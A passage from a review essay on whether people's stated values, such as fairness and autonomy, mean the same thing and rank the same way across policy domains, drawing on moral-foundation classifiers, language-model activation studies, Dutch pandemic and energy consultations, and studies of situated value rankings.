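The two example tweets in the paper don't clearly show a difference in attitude either. The All Lives Matter writer supports "civil disobedience" and rejects violence, pillage and mayhem. The Black Lives Matter writer objects to people who confuse acts of defiance with racist terrorism. Both distinguish resistance from violence, and they might well agree about a peaceful blockade. The two groups could have used different words because one was writing mainly about riots and the other about marches, which would be an application difference.

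The labelling is another possible cause. The paper defines the vice as a call to refrain from subverting authority or tradition, which fits a complaint about mayhem but not praise for defiance. If annotators gave both the same label, they were marking any tweet *about* subversion, whether for or against it, and a classifier would learn the vocabulary of both sides as one category.

Subversion stands out less than the example suggests. Its m-distance of 1.85 is the highest of the ten for this pair of topics, but the median for subversion over all 21 pairs is 2.00, so the two movements are closer on subversion than most pairs are. The scores for some of the most striking words are also based on very few tweets. "Embarrassing" has a z-score of 27.2 for degradation in the Baltimore tweets and −0.1 in the hurricane tweets, but only 28 Baltimore tweets are labeled as degradation. Liscio and colleagues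 warn that such observations might change with more data, and that even two datasets about the same protests would probably have a distance above zero, so judging whether 1.85 is large would require a same-domain baseline.

### Values inside a language model

Word lists treat "the same for all" and "equality" as unrelated, although both can express the same idea. Several researchers in 2026 instead looked for values in language models' internal representations, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. As a model reads a text, each layer represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. To detect fairness, for example, researchers look for a *direction*, a set of weights, one for each number, that gives texts expressing fairness a higher weighted sum than other texts. A simple way to find one is to subtract the average activations of neutral texts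 from the average activations of texts about fairness.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Unrelated directions in such a large space are nearly always close to perpendicular. If a model represented fairness the same way whatever the source of the text, datasets built on the same definition of fairness should yield similar directions.

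Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, compared directions from two datasets. The first has 40 pairs of sentences for each of six moral foundations, the usual five plus liberty, with a moral and a neutral sentence in each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them. The second consists of 30 of the moral foundations vignettes, the psychologists' descriptions of bad behaviour, with five for each foundation. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, the two directions for the same foundation had these similarities:

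| Foundation | Cosine similarity between the two datasets |
|---|---|
| Liberty | 0.21 |
| Sanctity | 0.20 |
| Care | 0.19 |
| Loyalty | 0.17 |
| Fairness | 0.14 |
| Authority | 0.07 |

Reblitz-Richardson takes the six positive similarities as evidence that the directions belong to the model and are not artefacts of one dataset. The similarities are higher than chance would produce, since those between random directions in this model would mostly be within 0.03 of zero. But they are low by two other comparisons. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the sentence pairs within the first dataset and recalculated the directions, their similarity to the originals was around 0.8, although that test used a different way of finding directions and much of the same data each time. Within the psychologists' descriptions, the directions for *different* foundations had an average similarity of at least 0.42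 at every layer. The fairness directions from the two datasets were thus less similar to each other than directions for different foundations within the psychologists' descriptions typically were.

Five descriptions are very few for estimating a direction in 4,096 dimensions, so noise could account for much of the mismatch. It would help to check whether the fairness direction from one dataset is closer to the other dataset's fairness direction than to its loyalty direction. If it isn't, the similarity may come from something all moral texts share.

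The directions did better in another of Reblitz-Richardson's tests, which used short stories about moral dilemmas. Directions from the plain sentences scored the moral text higher than its neutral partner in more than 90 per cent of pairs. However, the cut-off for deciding that a single text was moral did not carry over, and with the old cut-off the results for authority and loyalty were close to chance. AUC and F1 can differ in the same way, because a classifier can rank texts well and still put the boundary in the wrong place. But distinguishing moral from neutral text is an easy test, because a direction that responds to any moral content would pass it, whatever foundation it was supposed to represent.

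### From written scenarios to Reddit posts

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried a harder transfer. They expanded the psychologists' descriptions to about 200 per foundation with the help of GPT-5 mini, and extracted directions from 14 versions of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with a moral foundation.

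Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as highly separable, but the scores on Reddit are modest. Across the seven models without instruction training, the median AUC against a baseline of non-moral posts was highest for authority, at 0.61, and lowest for loyalty, at 0.56, not far above random guessing. Even these figures are inflated, because Yu and colleagues picked the best layer for each model and foundation using the same Reddit posts. They also considered only layers in which the direction scored moral posts higher than baseline posts. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline posts scored higher in a third of the layers. After instruction training, that happened in 4 per cent.

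Yu and colleagues also found that loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models. The score distributions for loyalty posts and authority posts were never more than 0.27 standard deviations apart, whereas those for sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart in the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B. If a direction taken from loyalty scenarios barely separates loyalty posts from authority posts, it is poorly suited to detecting a small change in what loyalty means.

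Yu and colleagues added each direction to a model's activations while it completed a questionnaire on moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's score for that foundation rose steadily with the strength of the addition. In 76 per cent of the cases they examined, pushing models away from authority and towards care also moved their answers on Schwartz's values as the researchers had predicted, for example towards universalism and away from tradition. So directions from written scenarios carry over to questionnaires better than to Reddit posts. Questionnaire items are short and explicit, like the scenarios, whereas people on Reddit seldom state the value behind a complaint.

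### Directions that follow the wording

A direction can also carry over between datasets because the datasets use the same words. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) looks for a direction that separates moral questions about rules from moral questions about consequences. The researchers found a direction using three of their four data sources and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each source in turn. Accuracy was at least 90 per cent on three of the four sources left out. These directions had a cosine similarity of 0.73 to 0.90 with the direction from all four sources, though some similarity was inevitable because they shared most of their training data with it. But when the researchers rewrote the questions to remove the template wording, accuracy fell to 59 per cent. A simple keyword search scored 75 per cent on the rewritten questions.

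Reblitz-Richardson's sentence pairs have a similar weakness. Their moral and neutral versions differ in a single loaded word, and according to Reblitz-Richardson's earlier paper *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), statistics about that word alone can separate such pairs in a model's activations. That paper introduces 200 harder pairs that share most of their words and whose moral difference depends on how the words combine. In some, the act stays the same and only the motive changes.

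A municipality that used activations to compare "fairness" in its two consultations would therefore face much the same difficulty as with Tomea. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.14 between directions from two datasets built on a single theory's account of fairness. If the directions for lockdown and heating had the same similarity, that figure alone would not show that residents had two ideas of fairness.

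## Values people express about pandemic, energy and housing policy

Two Dutch consultations from the spring of 2020 are much closer to the comments a municipality has to read than tweets about American politics or sentences written by a language model are. Both consultations used Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE), both were in Dutch, and their dates overlapped. Their participants differed, because one consultation was for the whole country and the other was for residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north.

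After choosing among the policy options in a PVE, for example by dividing a fixed number of points, participants can explain each choice in their own words. In the pandemic consultation, two participants explained their choices without naming a value. One wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again and wrote that loneliness and isolation were killing more people than the virus. The other wanted to lift all restrictions for people who were immune, because somebody had to keep the economy going.

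In *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, Liscio (2024) treats these explanations as two collections of opinions. The pandemic consultation ran from 29 April to 6 May and produced 59,461 opinions. The energy consultation ran from 10 April to 3 May and produced 3,221. Súdwest-Fryslân wanted its residents to help shape its renewable energy plans, partly because earlier projects had met resistance.

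### How Axies turns opinions into a list

Axies, named after the Greek word for values, is a method for finding the context-specific values in such a collection. A small group of annotators does the thinking, and a program decides what they read. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021), in *Axies*, describe the steps:

1. A language model turns every opinion into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings.
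2. The program shows an annotator the opinion that is least like anything the group has already seen.
3. The annotator decides what value lies behind the opinion, then adds a value with a name and keywords, changes an existing one, or moves on. Annotators stop when several opinions in a row have led to no changes.
4. The annotators pool their lists. The program shows them the two most similar values, and they merge the pair, reword it or leave it alone, then go on to the next pair.
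5. They write a defining goal for each remaining value, which states what somebody who holds it wants.

Values have embeddings too. If **n** is the embedding of a value's name and **k**₁ to **k**ₘ are those of its keywords, the embedding of the value is

**v** = (**n** + **k**₁ + … + **k**ₘ) / ‖**n** + **k**₁ + … + **k**ₘ‖

where the division only scales the result to length 1. In the second step, the program gives each unread opinion a score, which is its distance from the nearest opinion already shown to the group or the nearest value on the annotator's own list. It then picks the opinion with the highest score. Suppose opinions A, B and C score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, so the annotator sees B. If B prompts the annotator to add "energy independence", and C is only 0.1 away from that value, C's score drops to 0.1 and A comes next, although C had looked more novel a moment earlier.

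This saves annotators a lot of reading. They spent a little over an hour on average with each collection. Even at one opinion every ten seconds, three people with 70 minutes each would read about 1,260 pandemic opinions, or 2 per cent of the total. But the program looks for unusual opinions, so a concern raised by one person can be listed as easily as one raised by thousands. An Axies list shows which values came up, not how common or important they were. Liscio did not compare the method with annotators reading a random sample, so the benefit of choosing opinions this way is still unmeasured.

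Six researchers applied Axies in two groups of three, and each group worked on both domains. Group 1 reduced 35 values to 11 for the pandemic and 40 to 14 for energy. Group 2 reduced 32 to 9 for the pandemic and 37 to 13 for energy. Merging took each group a little under two hours per domain, so three people could produce a new list for a municipality's heat network in about three hours, which leaves the municipality little reason to reuse the list from lockdown.

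### Two groups, one set of opinions

The 20 pandemic values and 27 energy values have only one name in common, "fairness". But the two groups' lists for the same domain barely overlap either. They share only "autonomy" for the pandemic, and only "community" and "support" for energy. The small overlap between domains therefore doesn't by itself show that people care about different things in each.

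Many of the other names are near-synonyms, such as "economic prosperity" and "economic security". To check whether the groups had found the same values under different names, Liscio had crowd workers label 100 opinions per domain with both groups' lists, then compared the labels using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of opinions with both labels divided by the number with at least one. If eight opinions are labeled "economic prosperity", six are labeled "economic security" and four have both labels, the similarity is 4 / (8 + 6 − 4) = 0.4. Every value on one group's list had some overlap with a value on the other's, and Liscio concludes that the lists are consistent. This is a weak test, though, because a single shared opinion counts as overlap.

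The two groups sometimes used the same name for a value but defined it differently. For energy, group 1 defined community as creation and ownership by local people, while group 2 defined it as the feeling of doing things together and looking after one another. A resident who wants a village to own its wind turbine but doesn't want to spend more time with the neighbours holds the value only in group 1's sense. Both groups read about the same subject from the same collection, so some of the differences between a pandemic list and an energy list must come from the people who wrote the lists.

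### Which list helps with which decision

Two more people, whom Liscio calls policy experts, judged how useful the values would be to a policymaker. Both were graduate students with a background in technology and policy who already knew the two consultations. For each of the 47 specific values and Schwartz's ten, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that knowing citizens' preferences about that value would help them make a decision on the pandemic, and then did the same for energy.

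Liscio compared the ratings using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a value picked at random from one list is rated higher than a value picked at random from another, minus the chance that it is rated lower. It is 1 if every value on the first list is rated higher than every value on the second, and 0 if the two chances are equal.

| Decision about | Comparison | Cliff's delta | p |
|---|---|---|---|
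| Pandemic | Pandemic values over energy values | 0.82 | 0.001 |
| Pandemic | Pandemic values over Schwartz's | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Pandemic | Schwartz's values over energy values | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Energy | Energy values over pandemic values | 0.85 | 0.001 |
| Energy | Energy values over Schwartz's | 0.92 | 0.001 |
| Energy | Pandemic values over Schwartz's | 0.07 | 0.74 |

Each specific list did far better in its own domain. The last row matters most for a municipality tempted to reuse its records, because the lockdown values were no more useful for decisions about energy than ten untailored general values.

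The procedure partly explains the size of these effects. In Axies, annotators check their values against Schwartz's definition of a value, but without his requirement that values apply across situations, so they were supposed to produce specific ones. The raters did not know which list a value came from, but they saw its keywords and defining goal, which usually revealed the list. The keywords for "conformity" include "1.5 meter" and the initials of the Dutch public health institute, and those for "initiative" include solar panels and heat pumps. A rater who scored "conformity" low for energy may have been reacting to the keywords, and might have found the same value useful with keywords about building permits. The ratings are good evidence that a full entry from the lockdown list is a poor guide to energy policy, but weaker evidence that the underlying value is irrelevant there.

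A few values averaged above 3 in the other domain: control, fairness and equality from the pandemic lists, and inevitability, fairness and distrust from the energy lists. But the same two people had rated the specific values once before, and Liscio and colleagues (2021) reported that the values useful in both domains that time were autonomy, equality, inevitability, distributional justice, community and support. Only equality and inevitability appear in both sets of results.

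Two of these results are also odd. The defining goal of "control" is to have and respect regulations that stop the disease from spreading, yet the raters put it below 3 for the pandemic and above 3 for energy. Perhaps they were thinking of control in general and paid little attention to the goal. It is also doubtful whether "inevitability", the recognition that some steps have to be taken whether one likes them or not, is a value at all. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory System* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2025), which deals with conflicts between people's choices and their stated reasons, took its energy values from a list in *Participatory Value Evaluation as a Tool for Value Extraction and Opinion Mining* (Kaptein, 2020). It dropped a related label, "necessity", because, according to an appendix, it was not a well-formulated value. An argument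 that something has to happen can come up in any policy debate, which would explain why such a label looks useful everywhere.

### Clear names, uneven use

The other 72 of the evaluation's 80 participants were crowd workers. Each rated how clear the values on one list were, then labelled opinions from the domain that list was made for, with three workers per opinion. Other workers labelled the same opinions with Schwartz's ten values.

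The workers found Schwartz's values at least as clear as the specific ones. The average clarity rating was 4.58 out of 5 for Schwartz's list, 4.47 and 4.34 for the pandemic lists, and 3.95 and 4.29 for the energy lists. When they had to apply the values, the order reversed. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was lowest for Schwartz's list in both domains. Averaging the kappas that Liscio reports for individual values gives these results:

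| Domain | List | Average kappa | Highest kappa | Labels closest to fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Group 1 | 0.13 | Economic prosperity, 0.53 | Fairness, 0.14 |
| Pandemic | Group 2 | 0.25 | Economic security, 0.63 | Equality, 0.08 |
| Pandemic | Schwartz | 0.06 | Benevolence, 0.18 | Universalism, 0.09 |
| Energy | Group 1 | 0.16 | Landscape preservation, 0.63 | Equal opportunities, 0.15; distributional justice, −0.03 |
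| Energy | Group 2 | 0.23 | Freedom, 0.34 | Fairness, 0.14 |
| Energy | Schwartz | 0.10 | Power, 0.23 | Universalism, 0.10 |

The advantage of the specific lists is statistically significant in both domains (p = 0.02 for the pandemic and 0.03 for energy). Someone can understand "benevolence" and still not know whether a remark about reopening nursing homes expresses it. "Economic security" needs less interpretation because people who write about it tend to mention jobs, shops or bankruptcy.

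Agreement was still low on most values, and it was poor on every list for the labels closest to fairness. On "distributional justice", the workers agreed slightly less than chance would predict. This is partly because some of these values came up only a few times in 100 opinions. But the contrast with landscape preservation suggests that making a label more specific helps most when the value has a recognisable subject, such as money or scenery. Fairness can apply to anything people share out or any rule they must follow, and adding "distributional" does not help a crowd worker recognise it.

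Workers also used the specific values more often. In the pandemic opinions, values on the two specific lists received an average of about 22 and 19 labels each, compared with 11 for Schwartz's values. For energy, the averages were about 11 and 14, compared with 9. Liscio concludes that specific values are easier to recognise. That is probably right for the pandemic, but the evidence for energy is weaker than the totals suggest, because workers could choose from 14 and 13 values on the energy lists but only ten on Schwartz's.

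General values still have one advantage, since the same label exists in both domains, but that label covers several local concerns. In the energy opinions, universalism and self-direction each overlapped with several specific values. An official who learned that residents rank self-direction highly would not know whether they wanted to choose their own boiler or have their village run its own energy company.

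Nobody in this part of the experiment labelled energy opinions with a pandemic list, or pandemic opinions with an energy list. The crowd workers' results therefore show that labels specific to a domain work better in that domain than general labels do, but not how well they would work in other domains. Only the two raters judged any value outside the domain it came from.

### "Fairness" under lockdown and in energy policy

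Group 1 defined a value called "fairness" for the pandemic, and group 2 defined one for energy. Comparing only those two definitions would confuse a difference between domains with a difference between groups. It is safer to compare what each group wrote about one domain with what it wrote about the other.

| | Pandemic | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | *Fairness*: measures apply to everybody and do not single out groups, especially by age or region | *Distributional justice*: burdens and benefits are fairly spread. *Equal opportunities*: everybody gets a chance to take part and be heard |
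| Group 2 | *Equality*: all people get the same treatment and act for the common good | *Fairness*: benefits and responsibilities are properly divided |

On lockdown, both groups wrote about treating everybody the same, while on energy they wrote about dividing something up. The groups worked separately, so this pattern is unlikely to be one group's quirk. It also matches the hypothetical municipality's two consultations.

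The most likely explanation is that people apply the same value differently in each domain. A lockdown rule either covers you or it doesn't, so the obvious way for it to be unfair is to cover some people and not others. Energy policy creates costs, profits and unsightly turbines, so its fairness depends on how it distributes them. Someone who thinks that people deserve equal consideration could easily produce both columns of the table without changing that view.

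The treatment of place is harder to explain this way. For lockdown, group 1's definition names region as one of two unfair distinctions. For energy, group 2's keywords for fairness include "neighbourhoods differ", "local decision" and "Keep it local". If infection rates differed between regions, a regional rule would have reflected a real difference in risk, much as a local energy plan reflects real differences in housing. Rejecting regional lockdown rules while welcoming local energy plans could mean that people thought lockdown rules had to be more uniform to be fair, which would be a meaning shift. Or they may have thought that regional rules would fail because people would drive to the next province, a factual belief that the lists do not record.

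The difference in population is another possible explanation. Group 1's keywords for distributional justice include "not just in Friesland", and group 2's for fairness include the demand that every province take a share. Residents of a windy province stand to benefit from this idea of fairness. A national consultation on the same energy policies, or a consultation of Frisians alone on lockdown, might have produced a different definition.

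"Autonomy" shows how much can depend on the annotators. Both groups listed it as a value for the pandemic and defined it similarly, as making one's own decisions. Neither listed it as a value for energy, but both used it as a keyword there. Group 2 put it under "freedom", next to "my choice". Group 1 put it under "community", next to "self-management" and "Local needs", where it means that the community decides rather than the individual. Group 2 kept the individual sense after reading opinions from the same collection, but group 1's lists alone would have looked like good evidence that autonomy means something different in energy policy.

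All six annotators were between 20 and 35, highly educated and living in the Netherlands, and each worked on a research topic related to values. Not all of them were fluent in Dutch, so they read the opinions in machine-translated English, and some keywords in their lists are literal translations of Dutch phrases. One keyword for "acceptance of misbehavior" is "working black", which means undeclared work. One for "initiative" is "stick behind the door", an idiom for something that makes people keep their word. Annotators can probably guess what these phrases mean, but they would be less likely to notice if the program chose the wrong translation of *eerlijk*, which means "fair" in some sentences and "honest" in others. The definitions in the table are the annotators' summaries of translated remarks, and no resident has confirmed them.

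### Bicycle lanes and rents in Hamburg

There is no Axies list of values for housing, as there is for pandemic and energy policy. The nearest equivalent comes from Hamburg, where residents can comment online on plans for their neighbourhood. In *Cities for citizens! Public value spheres for understanding conflicts in urban planning*, Herzog, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) analysed 4,528 contributions from 24 consultations held between 2016 and 2021. The consultations covered urban planning as a whole, so housing is only one subject among many.

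The researchers used structural topic modelling, which finds groups of words that often occur in the same texts. It needs no labelled examples or list of values, so it can find subjects that nobody had thought of in advance. The researchers set the model to produce 30 topics, read contributions from each, and assigned topics to values where they thought the match was justified. This gave five broad values: economic opportunity, ecological quality, social equity, liveability, and health or safety. Nineteen topics reflected one value each.

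The researchers assigned values to the topics the program found, and some of their choices could have been different. They put wider bicycle lanes under social equity because the lanes make the city more accessible. They put parking spaces for residents under economic opportunity, following an older account of the economic city as a place of highways and markets. Another reader might have put bicycle lanes under safety or ecology, and parking under liveability. Social equity also includes a topic about marginalised people, with complaints about soaring rents and requests for subsidised homes, housing accessible to disabled people and places for the homeless to live. A planner who learned only that Hamburg's residents care about social equity would not know whether to build housing or widen bicycle lanes.

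Because one label covers so much variety in a single city, comparisons with other domains cannot be very exact, but some are still informative. Hamburg's health and safety contributions are mostly about dangerous traffic, while the Dutch pandemic lists define safety as staying healthy and free of infection, or as protection from the virus. As with seat belts and masks, this looks like a difference in application. Social equity is less clear. A tenant who wants subsidised rents is asking for help according to need, whereas equity in the pandemic lists means the same treatment for everybody. Both demands can come from one idea of fairness, but a person can also accept either and reject the other.

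### Who pays for a neighbourhood's heating

Every Dutch city must stop heating homes with natural gas by 2050, a change that involves both energy and housing policy. *How to build a campfire?* (van Uffelen, ten Caat and colleagues, 2026) reports a PVE on this subject in Noordoost, a relatively privileged part of Utrecht. This PVE is the closest real counterpart to the hypothetical municipality's second consultation.

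The 635 people who completed the exercise first divided 45 points among nine statements about what matters in the switch from gas heating, reflecting values such as equality, saving costs, individual freedom of choice, a collective approach and limiting climate change. They then set three sliders. One ran from collective heating to individual arrangements by households. Another determined whether all neighbourhoods would share the costs or each would pay its own. The last set the budget for fitting the new equipment into the streets. As participants moved the sliders, the screen showed the effect on users' costs, inequality among neighbourhoods, the pleasantness of their surroundings, and whether the neighbourhood would be off gas by 2050.

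Here, equality is tied to money and to places. The screen showed how unequal neighbourhoods would end up, not whether the same rule applied to every household, which is what "equality" was about in the pandemic list. The two meanings can conflict, because a rule that every neighbourhood pays its own costs treats all of them identically but could leave those with draughty houses much worse off. Someone who gave many points to "equality" in the lockdown sense might then choose a slider position that increases inequality as the screen measured it.

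We don't know how many participants, if any, understood the word that way. The researchers took the values from interviews, policy documents and a brainstorming session, and designed the questions with the municipality and a neighbourhood cooperative. The consultation therefore reflects what its designers thought equality was about in this domain, while an Axies list starts from what citizens wrote. Men, homeowners, retired people, people over 45 and the highly educated were overrepresented among the participants. Probably few tenants in poorly insulated flats took part, although they would have the most to say about a flat charge.

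Van Uffelen and colleagues would have officials use the results as material for a discussion with residents and experts, not as proof of which definition of justice is right. They hold that several conceptions of justice can be defensible in one place, that people's preferences may rest on false information or self-interest, and that a neighbourhood's residents can overlook people elsewhere and future generations. Kaptein similarly concluded that sorting PVE comments by value can inform policymakers but should never determine their decision. On this view, even a perfect record of what residents meant by fairness under lockdown would only contribute to the debate about heating.

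The Utrecht project also shows why some lockdown values might carry over quite well. Its model compared letting every household choose its own heating with steering nearly all of them towards a shared heat network. Free choice was the most expensive scenario overall and the shared network the cheapest. Freedom of choice therefore raises much the same problem as it did in the pandemic, when people who made their own decisions about risk could infect others. The harm here is a higher bill rather than an infection, but residents could mean the same thing by "freedom" in both cases, though they may not rank it equally highly.

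### Classifiers across the three domains

Training a classifier on pandemic opinions and testing it on opinions about energy or housing would directly measure how well value labels transfer. Liscio had both Dutch collections and ran cross-domain experiments with BERT, but used only the seven Twitter topics in them. Herzog and colleagues used a technique that learns no labels, and van Uffelen and colleagues had two researchers read the participants' explanations. These studies therefore give no direct evidence that value labels fail to transfer between pandemic, energy and housing policy. The indirect evidence comes from the separate lists, which partly reflect who compiled them, and from experiments with tweets about other subjects.

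Context-specific value lists complicate a direct test of transfer. A classifier trained on group 1's pandemic labels could match only "fairness" among group 2's energy labels, and none of group 1's own energy labels. Researchers would first have to label opinions from one domain with a list from another. This would take little work with the Dutch data, because the lists exist and 100 opinions from each domain already have labels from their own domain's lists. If some crowd workers applied the lockdown definition of fairness to the energy opinions and others applied the energy definition, the opinions on which they disagreed would show where the lockdown definition misleads.

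## When the ranking of values changes with the topic

Even if residents defined every value the same way in both consultations, a priority shift could still make the lockdown record a poor guide to their views on heating. Suppose safety always means protection from physical harm, and freedom always means deciding for yourself how to live. In 2020, the hypothetical municipality asks a resident about a ban on visitors, and she puts safety first. In 2022, it asks her about a rule that requires every household to replace its gas boiler, partly to prevent carbon monoxide poisoning, and she puts freedom first. Officials who had recorded "safety before freedom" in 2020 would wrongly expect her to support the boiler rule.

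She could give these answers even if she cared about the two values exactly as much in both years. Suppose her support for a rule is 0.6 times the safety it adds minus 0.4 times the freedom it takes away:

| Rule | Safety added | Freedom lost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on visitors | 5 | 3 | 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Compulsory boiler replacement | 1 | 3 | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 |

Her weights might still be 0.6 and 0.4, with the boiler rule adding little safety because few boilers leak. Or the two rules might add equal safety, and she might give freedom more weight when the government interferes with her home. A record of which value came first fits both explanations. Officials can reuse the weights if they are constant, once they have estimated what is at stake in the new decision, but they have to ask again if the weights change.

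### Predicting a ranking from a questionnaire

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's general priorities predict how they rank values in a concrete situation. Its dataset, Re3Culture, covers more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and more than 6,000 situated questions, which ask about a specific dilemma or choice. The detailed tables list 924 participants and 6,402 answers to 4,219 different questions. People who answered situated questions answered about 13 each on average, so only about 500 of the 924 can have answered any.

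1. Participants completed a 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values and another on cultural dimensions such as individualism.
2. They chose a topic, such as family or work, and a question that they rated at least 4 out of 5 for importance in their culture, distinctiveness and realism.
3. They selected the values that mattered for answering it from a list of plainly worded labels, added any that were missing, and ranked their selection.
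4. They wrote an answer guided by the ranking.

Participants answered questions and ranked values twice, once as they thought their community would expect and once for themselves. One question was whether a person should keep in the background and not seek the spotlight. A participant from Singapore ranked modesty first for the community, but personally ranked rewarding competence first, personal growth second and being genuine third.

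To compare these rankings with the questionnaire, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assign each label to one of Schwartz's ten values. The first-ranked value scored 2 and every other selected value scored 1. Suppose GPT-5.4 assigned the Singaporean participant's three labels to achievement, self-direction and benevolence. The scores would be 2, 1 and 1, which gives two comparisons, with achievement above self-direction and above benevolence. The questionnaire is right about a comparison if it puts the two values in the same order. The researchers leave out comparisons where the questionnaire ties the two values.

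The questionnaire predicted correctly about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did better than the questionnaires of other participants with dissimilar priorities, so it contained some information about the person, but very little to help predict a particular ranking.

This test ignores some of what the participants reported. Second and third place both score 1, so the test only measures whether the questionnaire identifies the top-ranked value among those a person selected. But selecting a value at all is also a sign of its priority. If people with high questionnaire scores for self-direction selected it more often, the questionnaire would have predicted something useful that the accuracy figure leaves out.

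The result still matters to researchers who use questionnaires to decide what a person would want. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 people completed the same 21-item questionnaire, and the researchers used their scores to decide which option in each dilemma fit their values and therefore which advice counted as aligned. If the questionnaire predicts people's priorities in particular situations as poorly there as in Re3Culture, many participants received "aligned" advice that did not match their priorities in the dilemma. The risk may be smaller there because the experiment compared broad groups of values, such as concern for others against personal success, and 88 per cent of participants leaned towards concern for others.

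### Conformity and self-direction change places

Yao and colleagues also averaged the rankings by topic. They first turned each answer's scores into shares that add up to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 1 become 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The order of conformity and self-direction depended on the topic:

| Topic | Conformity | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Law, rights and social justice | 0.201 | 0.153 |
| Personal life choices and life direction | 0.115 | 0.361 |

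An official who learned from questions about law that conformity ranks above self-direction would get the order wrong for careers or marriage. Self-direction leads in life choices by about five times as much as conformity leads in law, so a single ranking averaged over the two topics would put self-direction first and be wrong about law.

These shares combine how often people select a value with how highly they rank it. If people select one value in 20 per cent of their answers and always rank it first of three, its average share is 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10. If they select another value in 60 per cent of their answers but never rank it first, its average share is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The second value has the larger share even though people rank it lower whenever they select both. Part of the reversal could therefore come from a change in how often people select each value. Questions about life choices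 probably offer more labels about choosing for oneself and fewer about following rules. A stricter comparison would use only answers in which people selected both conformity and self-direction. Participants also chose their own topics, so the people who answered about law may not be the same as those who answered about life choices.

The comparison also assumes that each label means the same thing in every topic. GPT-5.4 classified the labels under Schwartz's values without the questions they came from, so it had to classify a label the same way whatever the topic. In a question about a family dispute, the common label "following laws and established rules" might mean not upsetting relatives, which is conformity in Schwartz's sense. In a question about courts, it might mean that the law should protect people from arbitrary power, which is closer to security. If the model classified both as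 conformity, some of conformity's lead in the law questions would come from a change in meaning but appear in the averages as a change in priority.

In another comparison, which used the original labels instead of Schwartz's ten values, rankings were most alike when they shared both a culture and a topic, and less alike across topics even within one culture. Yao and colleagues conclude that people's priorities may be reusable in related situations but not everywhere. That is plausible, though questions on the same topic also tend to offer similar lists of values, which would make the rankings more alike regardless of people's priorities.

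The situated rankings seem to contain real information. When a language model compared participants' written answers with their rankings, it found a conflict in 4.7 per cent of cases, rising to 15.5 per cent after the researchers swapped the top two values. But the answers clearly showed the order of the values only about a third of the time, which is a reason to ask people for their ranking rather than infer it from their decisions.

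### Saying and choosing

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) inferred priorities from decisions. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. Two language models wrote possible actions for each request, each meant to express one of Schwartz's values. Forty-seven Americans completed a 40-item values questionnaire and then chose among four such actions in each of about 110 scenarios. The importance of the ten values in the questionnaire had a correlation of 0.41 with how often people chose actions expressing them. For ten language models, the correlation averaged 0.32.

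The correlation of 0.41 for people is weak evidence of what Huang, Qin and colleagues call a gap between knowing and acting. It appears to compare the group's average questionnaire scores with its average choices, which leaves only ten points, one for each value. With ten points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so 0.41 is compatible with no relationship and with a strong one. When people saw a scenario again in the same session with the options in a different order, they made the same choice 69.4 per cent of the time, so no questionnaire could predict their choices perfectly.

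The choices may not have measured priorities very well either. On average, people's choices correlated at 0.99 with the language models', although individuals differed widely. People and models may share the same priorities in these situations, or some of the actions may have been better advice than others. If the action written to express power is tactless and the one written to express benevolence is sensible, someone who cares a lot about power may still choose the sensible one.

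### Language models in concrete conflicts

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* asked ten models for open-ended answers instead of a choice from a list. The researchers wrote a public, a professional and a personal scenario for each of 12 pairs of values that Schwartz's theory treats as opposed, such as power and universalism. In one scenario, a government proposes total data surveillance to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 6 for how well it fitted a value, and the researchers compared these scores with each model's own answers to a 40-item questionnaire, after adjusting for each model's average.

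| Value | Average change from questionnaire to conflicts | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

The models split evenly on security and achievement. The researchers describe the overall pattern as a move from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities, but tradition and conformity don't fit it easily. The two are closely related in Schwartz's theory, and in this experiment both were set against the same three values (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism), so a general change in priorities should have moved them in the same direction. The questionnaire may explain part of the difference, since some of its items on tradition concern religious belief. A language model may rate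 itself low on those items and still recommend respecting a family custom, in which case tradition rose because the questionnaire had measured something else.

The researchers also asked models to argue in a role, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist. For 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the score was highest when the role favoured the value, lowest when the role opposed it, and in between when the model had no role. A model's ranking therefore depends on its assigned role as well as on the topic. However, the case a model argues on request is weak evidence of what it would do if it weren't asked to argue that case.

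### A stable order with shifts by subject

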